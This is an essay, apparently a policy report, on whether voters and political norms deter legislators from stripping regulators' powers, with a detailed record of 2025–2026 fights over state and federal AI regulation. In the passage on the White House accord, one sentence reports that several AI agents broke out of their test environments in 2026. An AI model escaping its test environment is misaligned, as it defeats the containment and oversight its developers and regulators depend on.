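Both norms protect the people who make decisions more than the powers they hold. Politicians came to think it wrong to add justices to the Supreme Court or to bully a central banker, but they remained free to limit which cases the justices hear and which loans the central bank makes. Taking away a regulator's legal powers is like imposing those limits, so neither norm protects against it.

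Each norm also rests on a simple rule. The Supreme Court should have nine justices, and a president should not set interest rates before an election. The second rule is less exact, because a president may voice an opinion about rates without giving an order. Neither rule requires a view on whether a particular ruling or interest rate was right, which may be why people in both parties could accept them.

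Politicians and commentators associate each rule with one episode, which they simplify. They recall Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the Court as a flagrant overreach that Congress rejected, although it nearly passed, and the inflation of the 1970s as the result of a president pressuring a central banker, although oil prices and honest mistakes contributed. Roosevelt's plan failed before it could do any damage, so its opponents had to persuade others that it would have been harmful, whereas inflation hurt nearly everyone and economists could cite figures.

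The Court's defenders are mostly politicians, lawyers and voters, who react over months, while investors can respond to an attack on a central bank within hours by demanding higher interest rates from the government. That pressure does not always stop a determined leader. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. He kept pressing for low rates as inflation passed 80% in 2022, and still won re-election in 2023.

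In each case, support from both parties came late and was easier while neither had much to gain from breaking the rule. Grove sees a convention on the Court's size about twenty years after Roosevelt's plan, and Clinton's rule of silence came over forty years after the accord. Both norms came under open attack again within a few years of 2018, once a party or a president badly wanted a different result.

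## Survey and experimental evidence: whether voters punish attacks on institutions

If no court enforces a norm, someone else has to punish those who break it, and in a democracy the obvious candidates are voters. In *Curbing the Court* (2020), Bartels and Johnston argue that Americans support curbs on the Supreme Court when they dislike its decisions, especially when the parties are far apart. They are disputing what they describe as a long-standing view among political scientists, that voters value the Court for its own sake and would turn even against politicians of their own party who attacked it.

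Politicians behave this way. When the Court established a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, Bobby Jindal, the Republican governor of Louisiana, suggested abolishing the Court to save money, yet he supported its 2010 ruling that let corporations spend without limit on elections. Leading Democrats praised the marriage ruling and attacked the one on election spending. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether voters are more consistent. They describe an imaginary politician to a large group of people and randomly vary one detail, such as his party, so that any systematic difference in the answers must come from that detail.

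### Taking cases away from the Supreme Court

*The Costs of Court Curbing* (Driscoll and Nelson, 2023) is the most direct test of how voters respond to jurisdiction stripping. Some respondents read about a US senator who backed a plan to stop the Supreme Court deciding cases on controversial issues like abortion and school prayer. Others read that he opposed the plan, or that he had only issued a statement honouring the Court. Driscoll and Nelson combined four answers into a score from 0 to 1: approval of the senator, approval of what he proposed, willingness to campaign for him, and willingness to vote for him.

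When respondents did not know the senator's party, he scored 0.14 lower if he backed the plan than if he opposed it, and 0.19 lower than if he honoured the Court. These effects are moderately large, about half a standard deviation. Part of the drop may reflect dislike of the plan rather than a wish to punish the senator, since the score includes both. Party made a bigger difference, as a senator who backed the plan scored 0.42 among respondents from his own party and 0.19 among those from the other.

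The penalty also came mainly from people who already thought highly of the Court. Among the third of respondents with the most respect for it, the penalty for backing the plan rather than opposing it was about 0.20. Driscoll and Nelson found no evidence of a penalty among the other two-thirds.

They also asked respondents to divide $1,000 in campaign donations between the senator, his opponent and a different Senate race. When respondents did not know his party, a senator who backed the plan received $132 less than one who opposed it, and his opponent gained almost exactly that amount. When he belonged to their own party, he received $104 less, but only $29 of that went to his opponent and the rest went to the other race. These respondents were unhappy with their senator but did not want to help replace him.

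In a second experiment, respondents chose between pairs of candidates who differed in their party, their policies and their position on the Court. When a Democrat faced a Republican, respondents were about 4 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate who supported a curb on the Court. Belonging to the respondent's party raised a candidate's chances by about 25 points, and supporting background checks for gun buyers or protection from discrimination for LGBT people raised them by 13 to 15. The penalty for supporting a curb rose to about 6 points in a primary, where voters could punish a candidate without helping the other party. The 4-point figure is an average across five kinds of curb, only one of which was jurisdiction stripping.

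Ura and Wohlfarth (2021), in *Greater public confidence in the US Supreme Court predicts more jurisdiction stripping*, report that Congress takes more cases away from the Court when people trust it more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if public respect protected the Court. The study was not an experiment, so some third factor could explain the pattern. Legislators may also see more reason to limit a court when people take its rulings seriously.

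### Taking powers away from an agency

This research rarely covers regulators, but Driscoll and Nelson (2023), in *Are courts "different?"*, compared an attack on the Supreme Court with a similar attack on an agency. In their summer 2019 survey, one group of respondents read about a senator's bill to restrict the Court's ability to decide cases about the treatment of LGBT students in public schools. A second group read that the senator's bill would restrict the Department of Education's ability to regulate the same subject. A third group read about a bill to rename a post office after Benjamin Franklin.

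The senator who wanted to rename the post office scored 0.52 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. Stripping the department of powers lowered the score by 0.07, and doing the same to the Court lowered it by 0.13. On this evidence, voters punish a politician for taking powers away from a regulator about half as much as for taking them away from the Court.

The difference between the two targets depended on whether the senator shared the respondent's party. When he came from the other party, respondents judged an attack on the Court 0.10 more harshly than an attack on the department. When he came from their own party, the gap was 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance. The senator's party made no difference to how respondents judged the attack on the department. When Driscoll and Nelson looked at voting intentions alone, they found that respondents did not punish an attack on the Court more than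 one on the department, even when the senator belonged to the other party.

The 0.07 probably overstates the strength of the norm against stripping regulators. Hardly anyone objects to renaming a post office, but many people care about the rights of LGBT students, so some respondents would have marked the senator down for his position on those rights even if he had never mentioned the department. The department was also an unusual choice of regulator. It is part of the president's cabinet, and in 2019 a Trump appointee ran it, so respondents who wanted more protection for LGBT students had little reason to trust it with the subject. Only 45% of the sample thought it was doing a good job, compared with 65% for the Supreme Court. A food-safety inspectorate or a central bank might do better.

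### Court-packing and other changes to the courts

Unlike taking cases away, adding judges leaves a court with all its powers, and may even make those powers more useful to the party that appoints the new judges. In *Accountability for Court Packing* (2023), Nelson and Driscoll tested reactions to a proposal to add about 250 judges to the lower federal courts, roughly a third more. Some respondents read that legal experts from both parties saw the proposal as an attempt to clear a backlog of cases, while others read that the experts saw it as an attempt to "stack" the courts with like-minded judges.

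Support for the senator changed by about half a standard deviation depending on how his motive was described. His party also mattered. A senator from the respondent's own party with a plan presented as efficient scored higher than one from the other party with an openly political plan, by more than half the length of the scale. People who respected the courts punished the other party's senator more than people who did not, but they did not punish their own party's senator more. In the jurisdiction-stripping experiment, however, respect for the Court led people to withdraw money from their own side. A likely reason is that court packing gives a party's supporters friendly judges, while jurisdiction stripping only prevents certain rulings.

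Roosevelt first presented his 1937 plan as a way to help overworked judges, and these results suggest why a politician might frame a plan that way. But the evidence on framing is mixed. Nelson and Driscoll cite an experiment by Albertus and Grossman in the United States, Argentina, Mexico and Brazil, in which respondents preferred court-packing by their own party, but the reason given for it did not affect their views.

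Surveys from the time show that politics similarly influenced opinion about Roosevelt's plan. Badas (2019), in *Policy Disagreement and Judicial Legitimacy*, found that people who supported the New Deal were more likely to support both enlarging the Court and limiting its jurisdiction. Roosevelt had just won 46 of 48 states, yet Gallup's polls in 1936 and 1937 never found a majority for curbing the Court, according to *Public Response to Proposals to Reform the Supreme Court*. Some of his own voters must therefore have opposed it, though the polls don't show whether they thought it wrong or just unwise.

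Clark and Kastellec (2015), in *Source Cues and Public Support for the Supreme Court*, tested two other changes: limiting judges to 18-year terms, and letting Congress and the president reverse the Court's rulings. They measured support for the proposal, not for the politician behind it. When the question attributed the idea to "some people", 78% approved of the term limit but only 30% approved of reversing rulings, so respondents did distinguish a mild change from a drastic one. After adjusting for age, education and similar differences, 78% of Democrats backed the term limit when Democrats proposed it and 59% when Republicans did. Among Republicans, 74% backed it when their own party proposed it and 56% when Democrats did. Most of the difference came from people rejecting the other party's idea, since support was no higher when their own party proposed the limit than when "some people"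 did.

European voters may be more protective of their courts. In *Citizens' Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend ran the same experiment in Britain and eight EU countries and found that even government supporters tended to reject reforms that would give the government more power over judges. But respondents gave up nothing by rejecting a reform in a survey. The American experiments also found considerable disapproval, which shrank mainly when acting on it meant helping the other party.

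| Experiment | Respondents | Proposal | Did people go easier on their own party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driscoll and Nelson, senator's position on the Court | 2,000 Americans, 2021 | Jurisdiction stripping | The penalty was similar for both parties, but donors would not fund their own senator's opponent |
| Driscoll and Nelson, choice of candidates | 1,000 paid online workers, 2019 | Five curbs, including jurisdiction stripping | No |
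| Driscoll and Nelson, Court and agency | 1,586 Americans, 2019 | Stripping the Court or the Department of Education | Yes for the Court, no for the department |
| Nelson and Driscoll | A national survey in 2018; 2,500 and 1,500 paid online workers, 2018 and 2019 | Court-packing | Yes |
| Clark and Kastellec | 494, 1,311 and 552 paid online workers, 2012 | Term limits; reversing rulings | Yes |

### How many votes a breach can cost

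To judge whether he will lose his seat, a legislator needs to know how many of his own supporters would desert him, which a penalty on a scale from 0 to 1 does not show. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings or closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party. *When Trump stretches democratic norms, do voters care* (2018), an early account of the results in The Monkey Cage, reported an average loss of 11 percent for undemocratic candidates. People with strong loyalties to a party or a policy punished such candidates less, and the gap widened as the candidates' policies became more extreme.

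Party loyalties matter a great deal in a contest between two parties. Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would realistically vote against the candidate they otherwise preferred because of an undemocratic position. They also studied a 2017 election in Montana, where the Republican candidate assaulted a reporter the day before the vote. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare votes cast before and after the assault. In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik concluded that if so few voters punish their own side in one of the oldest democracies, nobody should be surprised when voters in younger ones fail to stop an aspiring autocrat.

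Even so, a candidate can lose a close race if 3.5% of his supporters switch to his only opponent. If he would normally win 51.5% of the vote, he loses 1.8 points and finishes with 49.7%. If he would normally win 53%, he finishes with 51.1% and keeps his seat. The switchers change the result only when his normal share is below about 51.8%, a lead of 3.6 points. If they stay at home instead, his normal lead has to be below about 1.8 points for him to lose.

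Few American legislators face races that close. Driscoll and Nelson cite a finding that half the winners of congressional races with no incumbent take more than 60% of the vote. A candidate with 60% would lose only if more than a sixth of those voters switched to the opponent. A party with a narrow majority might still worry, because losing three or four marginal seats could cost it control of the chamber.

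The 3.5% figure is probably too high for a regulator. Closing polling stations to win an election is a much more obvious abuse than removing an agency's power to issue licences, which many voters would not hear about. The calculation also assumes that the candidate wins no new votes. A politician who strips an unpopular regulator of its powers may please more people than he offends, and businesses that dislike the regulator may fund his advertising.

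### What polls about regulators and AI measure

Someone who tells a pollster that the president should not dismiss or threaten Federal Reserve officials may have no view on whether Congress should narrow the Fed's powers. Another respondent might object to a president firing members of the Federal Trade Commission but still think the commission has too much power.

Polls on AI show strong support for regulation, though the wording matters. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 Americans, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Because it includes a trade-off, this question is more demanding than one that simply asks whether AI should be safe. In a Pew Research Center survey published the same year, 58% worried more that the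 government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Neither question mentions a regulator or what people would give up to keep one.

A YouGov poll in May 2025 came closer to measuring opinion on stripping regulatory power. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, commissioned the poll, and voters opposed the moratorium by about three to one. This is evidence that people can object to taking regulatory power away, at least when a pollster explains the proposal. But they may have objected because they wanted the particular laws at risk, such as those protecting children, or because they thought Washington should not overrule the states.

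In one exit poll of the November 2026 congressional elections, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said both subjects weighed heavily on their choice. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

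These figures combine two issues, data centres and AI safety, that can lead voters to different positions. Someone worried about their electricity bill may have voted against a data centre without thinking about the safety of AI models. The exit polls also measure how much people cared, not what they wanted. Some voters who oppose data centres might want to take powers away from an agency that keeps approving them.

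A person can want strict rules for AI and still accept the removal of a regulator's powers. She may think the regulator is doing a bad job, or that a different body would do better. She may believe a legislator who says a new federal law will replace the state powers it displaces, and be unable to tell whether the new law is weaker. Or she may object to the removal but vote for the legislator anyway because she agrees with him about taxes. Conversely, someone who thinks AI rules are too strict may still object when a legislature disables a regulator during an investigation, as Senator Norris opposed Roosevelt's court plan although he shared its aims. The AI polls above cannot identify such people.

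### An experiment on a frontier-AI regulator

Researchers could extend the comparison of the Supreme Court and the Department of Education to find out how many such people exist. Respondents would choose between two candidates for Congress, one of whom had voted to remove an institution's powers. The researchers would randomly vary whether the institution was a frontier-AI regulator, a central bank, a food-safety inspectorate or a court. They would also vary whether that candidate belonged to the respondent's party, and whether the law offered no replacement, an equally strong one or a weaker one.

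The design would need one more comparison, which the 2019 study lacked. Some respondents should read about a candidate who voted to loosen the rules but left the regulator's powers intact. If voters punish this candidate as much as the one who removed the powers, they are defending a policy, but if they punish the one who removed the powers more, they object to the method. Before the experiment, respondents should also say whether they think the regulator is too strict, so that researchers can identify those who think it is but still object to removing its powers.

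The replacement would help separate two further explanations. Voters who only want AI companies to face strong oversight should accept an equally strong new regulator, while those who think it wrong to dismantle a working regulator should still object, though perhaps less. Comparing responses to the equal and the weaker replacement would show whether people notice the difference, which matters because legislators can describe almost any replacement as adequate.

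Such an experiment would have to be large. Driscoll and Nelson found a penalty of roughly 4 points for curbing the Court. To detect a difference of that size between two versions reliably, researchers would need about 2,450 answers to each version. Testing whether the penalty disappears for candidates from the voter's own party would take about four times as many answers in total. Asking each person to judge several pairs of candidates would reduce the number of people needed.

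Researchers should measure votes and donations as well as disapproval, because the earlier experiments show how much these can differ. They could also test Weingast's theory by describing the same loss of power to some respondents as a repeal and to others as a series of budget cuts.

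## The record so far: what legislatures have done to AI regulators

Legislatures have had little time to take powers away from frontier-AI regulators, because hardly any existed before 2026. By December 2026, the European Commission and a few American states had statutory powers over the developers of the most capable models. The US federal government and Britain relied on bodies that no legislature had set up to regulate those developers. Most disputes so far have therefore been about whether regulators should get powers, or when those powers should start.

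### Regulators with statutory powers

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

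Only the Commission, the regulator's parent institution, can propose a law removing these powers. The European Parliament would then have to approve it, along with at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission's control over proposals protects the powers only while the commissioners want to keep them, and they have already proposed lightening other parts of the Act. The AI Office would be easier to dissolve because the Commission created it by its own decision in 2024, but its powers would stay with the Commission.

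California's frontier-AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators originally passed a stronger version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of this ban before it came into force, so no regulator ever held that power.

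Illinois has a frontier-AI law too. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a federal draft bill appears to borrow from all three states. Each state legislature can repeal its own law by ordinary legislation, but Congress could displace all three laws with one statute.

### Bodies that act without a statute

In 2023 the US Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and later gave it the name in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI tests models that developers choose to share. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.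 The department also told the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments.

Because no statute protects CAISI, the executive can weaken it without asking Congress. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

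In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought the move could bring it more influence and money.

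The White House also runs its own review of new models, under an executive order of 2 June 2026 published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and says that nothing in the section setting it up authorises mandatory licensing.

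Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic saw no workable way to enforce this and took the models offline for weeks. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and received approval for a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress.

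Export controls have a statutory basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but that law contains no procedure for approving the release of a model to Americans. Londoño (2026), *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA for AI"*, objects that companies cannot see the standard or appeal a decision. He writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, which dislikes pre-approval of any kind, yet he too wants Congress to put the process into law. The administration completed a framework for the reviews in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

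A president could end the review by signing another order. A statute would limit what officials can do to developers, but it would also make the review harder to abolish, since a later president would need Congress to repeal the statute.

After several AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord in September promising internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord gives regulators no powers for Congress to take away.

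Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no power to compel developers to share models, and ministers could close it without an Act of Parliament.

| Body | Legal basis | Strongest power | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | AI Act | Restricting or recalling a model; fines of up to 3% of turnover | A new EU law, which only the Commission can propose |
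| California, New York and Illinois | State statutes | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | A state law, or federal preemption |
| CAISSI | Decision of the Commerce Department | Testing models that developers share | A decision by the executive |
| White House review | Executive order, with export controls in reserve | Keeping a model off the market in practice | A new order for the review; a statute to narrow export controls |
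| UK AI Security Institute | Decision of ministers | Testing models that developers share | A decision by ministers |

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The bill passed by a single vote, and some members had not noticed the clause. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the clause, later called it a "messaging amendment". MeriTalk's *Obernolte* quotes him as saying he was "flabbergasted" that it got through the House.

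The Senate's version applied only to states that wanted certain federal broadband money, because a budget bill may contain only budget matters. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on imitating people's voices. Blackburn decided the exemptions were too weak and withdrew her support. Early on 1 July she offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1.

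The budget bill needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 Senate seats. Senators could have displaced state laws without any Democratic votes but chose not to, so the filibuster does not explain this result.

But the tally overstates how many senators objected. With all 47 Democrats opposed, four Republicans were enough to remove the moratorium. Once it was clear that four would vote to remove it, the other Republicans gained nothing by defending it and risked attack adverts about children and chatbots. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and by September he was calling the idea "not at all dead", as Butler recounts.

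#### The reasons senators and governors gave

Many senators worried about overriding states on subjects such as child safety and copyright, according to Lima-Strong's *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (2025). Blackburn argued that Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before blocking state laws. In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, summed up the main objection as "you can't preempt something with nothing".

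Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, praised the rest of the budget bill but asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. They argued that states needed the power to protect their residents from a fast-changing technology. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, called the clause a violation of states' rights.

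These reasons are poor evidence of a norm against stripping regulators of their powers. Blackburn's objection depended on the lack of a federal replacement. If she had thought it wrong to take enforcement powers away from state officials, a federal law would not have resolved her objection. In 2026 she drafted a bill that would have written Trump's executive order against state AI laws into statute, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*.

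The governors appealed to the principle that Congress should leave states free to govern, but they also stood to lose power themselves. Greene's objection is slightly better evidence, because she held no state office and had supported the bill. But a principle about state authority protects a state regulator only against Congress. California's legislature could repeal its frontier-AI law without violating that principle, and Congress could likewise abolish a federal AI agency.

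The moratorium vote was also a poor test of support for frontier-AI regulators because none of the three state laws was in force in July 2025. Senators were mainly protecting laws about children, artists and consumers. Most of them would probably have found it easier to explain a vote to displace rules about catastrophic risks from a handful of companies than a vote to displace those laws.

In November 2025, even after that vote, House leaders considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called it "a poison pill" and promised to block it. This attempt also failed, but this time the Senate's 60-vote threshold probably helped defeat it, since Democrats had enough seats to stop the bill.

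### Executive Order 14365 and pressure on the states

After Congress declined twice, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Besides creating the Justice Department task force and placing conditions on broadband money, the order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and asked other agencies to consider withholding grants. It also told officials to recommend to Congress a federal law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

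Members of both parties objected to the order. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made a legal as well as a political objection when he replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Officials carried out the order slowly. The task force started in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list and two other proceedings had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

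The administration may have had more effect when it opposed bills that had not yet passed. In February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

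The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Republican voters evidently did not reject him over the bill, though one primary is not enough to tell whether it helped him. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado is the only American state that has replaced a major AI law. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that systems helping to make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, did not discriminate. It was not about frontier models. The attorney general was to enforce the act from February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026.

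Before that date, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, as did the Justice Department. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers and takes effect in January 2027. The attorney general will still be responsible for enforcement, but with less to enforce.

It is hard to tell how much the federal pressure mattered. Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the original Act in 2024, and technology companies had lobbied against it ever since. The lawsuits may only have helped opponents of the Act who were already winning.

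Legislators delayed the Act and then replaced it, so the attorney general never brought a case under the original. The change was easier because nobody had won compensation under the Act, few companies had finished preparing for it, and no investigation was under way that could prompt the kind of complaint made in Congress about interference in pending cases. A regulator that has not started work has had no chance to attract the defenders described in policy feedback theory.

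### The EU's postponement of high-risk duties

The EU also changed its law shortly before part of it was due to apply. The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. For most of these systems, the duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force six days earlier and delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, it delayed the duties by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

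The Commission argued that companies could not sensibly comply because the technical standards were late. That was true, but businesses had also lobbied for lighter rules, and a shorter delay might have been enough. National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, must now wait to enforce these duties.

The AI Office fared better. The Omnibus left its enforcement date of 2 August 2026 unchanged and gave it a larger role in supervising AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Legislators also added a ban on AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus was therefore not simply deregulation, since it delayed some regulators' work but expanded another's.

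A delay doesn't stop anything a regulator is already doing, and legislators can defend it as temporary and later extend it. Opponents of the high-risk duties now have more time to seek another postponement or a repeal, and the duties will have few organised defenders until they take effect.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, is the most serious current proposal to take powers away from existing frontier-AI regulators. It began as part of the long draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. That draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but let them regulate how people use the models.

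In exchange, the draft offered federal oversight. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have written the Commerce Department's testing centre into law and given it $300 million over three years, about ten times its current annual budget. The federal audit duties would have expired when the limits on states did.

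Two technology trade associations backed the draft. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the industry would use the limits to challenge state laws in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, told a Washington panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

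Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's law already requires incident reporting and transparency about risks, but not outside audits. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether Section 9(b) would affect laws already in force, but Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

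As well as removing regulatory power, the bill would give some to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Neither California nor New York can do that, so supporters could say that regulators as a whole would end up stronger. But fewer officials would hold the power, and the commerce secretary could choose not to use it. Under the original bill, states would have had less ability to act in the secretary's place.

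#### The change to floor preemption

On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would replace Section 9(b) with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues reported that she had not released the full text by the end of November and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

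The timing suggests that the election caused the change. In July, Trahan needed Republican votes in a Republican House and was willing to displace state laws. By November, she expected a Democratic majority that wanted to keep those laws. The same political pressure would work in the other direction if the majority changed.

A floor would protect state regulators better than the original clause, but it would leave room for lawsuits. Suppose the federal law required a report within 72 hours and a yearly audit, while a state required a report within 24 hours and no audit. A court might compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time, and a company could use the uncertainty to delay enforcement. The final text could reduce this problem by allowing any state duty that a company can meet while obeying the federal law.

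The industry has not accepted a floor. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at the December panel that companies need consistent rules in all 50 states. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

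| Attempt | Form | Result by December 2026 | Power a regulator had been using and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Preemption through conditions on funding | Removed from the budget bill; left out of the defence bill | None |
| Executive Order 14365 | Executive pressure, which is not stripping | Lawsuits and threats to funding; no state law displaced | None |
| Colorado's AI Act | Delay, then repeal and replacement | A weaker law from January 2027 | None, because the original never took effect |
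| EU Omnibus | Delay | High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | None; the AI Office gained some |
| FRONTIER Act | Preemption, with a proposed change to floor preemption | Not passed | None so far |

No legislature in the five cases took away a power that a frontier-AI regulator was using. This is weak evidence that such powers are safe, because California's attorney general has had them for less than a year and the AI Office for four months, and the risk of closure for American agencies has tended to grow during their early years. Legislatures also seem to find it easiest to weaken a regulator before it starts work, as in Colorado and Utah, and a list of lost powers omits those cases.

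### What to expect from the new Congress

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can stop a federal bill against state AI rules by not bringing it to a vote. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* considers such a law far less likely than before and advises companies to keep complying with state requirements. The Justice Department can continue to sue states without Congress.

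Creating a federal regulator will be much harder. If every Democrat supports a bill, it still needs four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes it, an override needs 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. His administration has opposed binding safety requirements, although it has shown with Anthropic that it will restrict a model when it chooses.

Democrats also disagree about how to regulate AI. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants that agency to be independent,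 but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss its leaders.

Investigations will probably come first, because they need neither Republican votes nor the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take over part of their work.

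At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, although voters had told exit pollsters that AI mattered to them. Schruers expected some legislation but doubted that it would be broad.

A narrower power could still pass as part of a spending or defence bill that the president would be reluctant to veto. Congress considers such bills every year, so opponents could use the next one to restrict the power.

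## When removing a frontier-AI regulator's powers could become unacceptable

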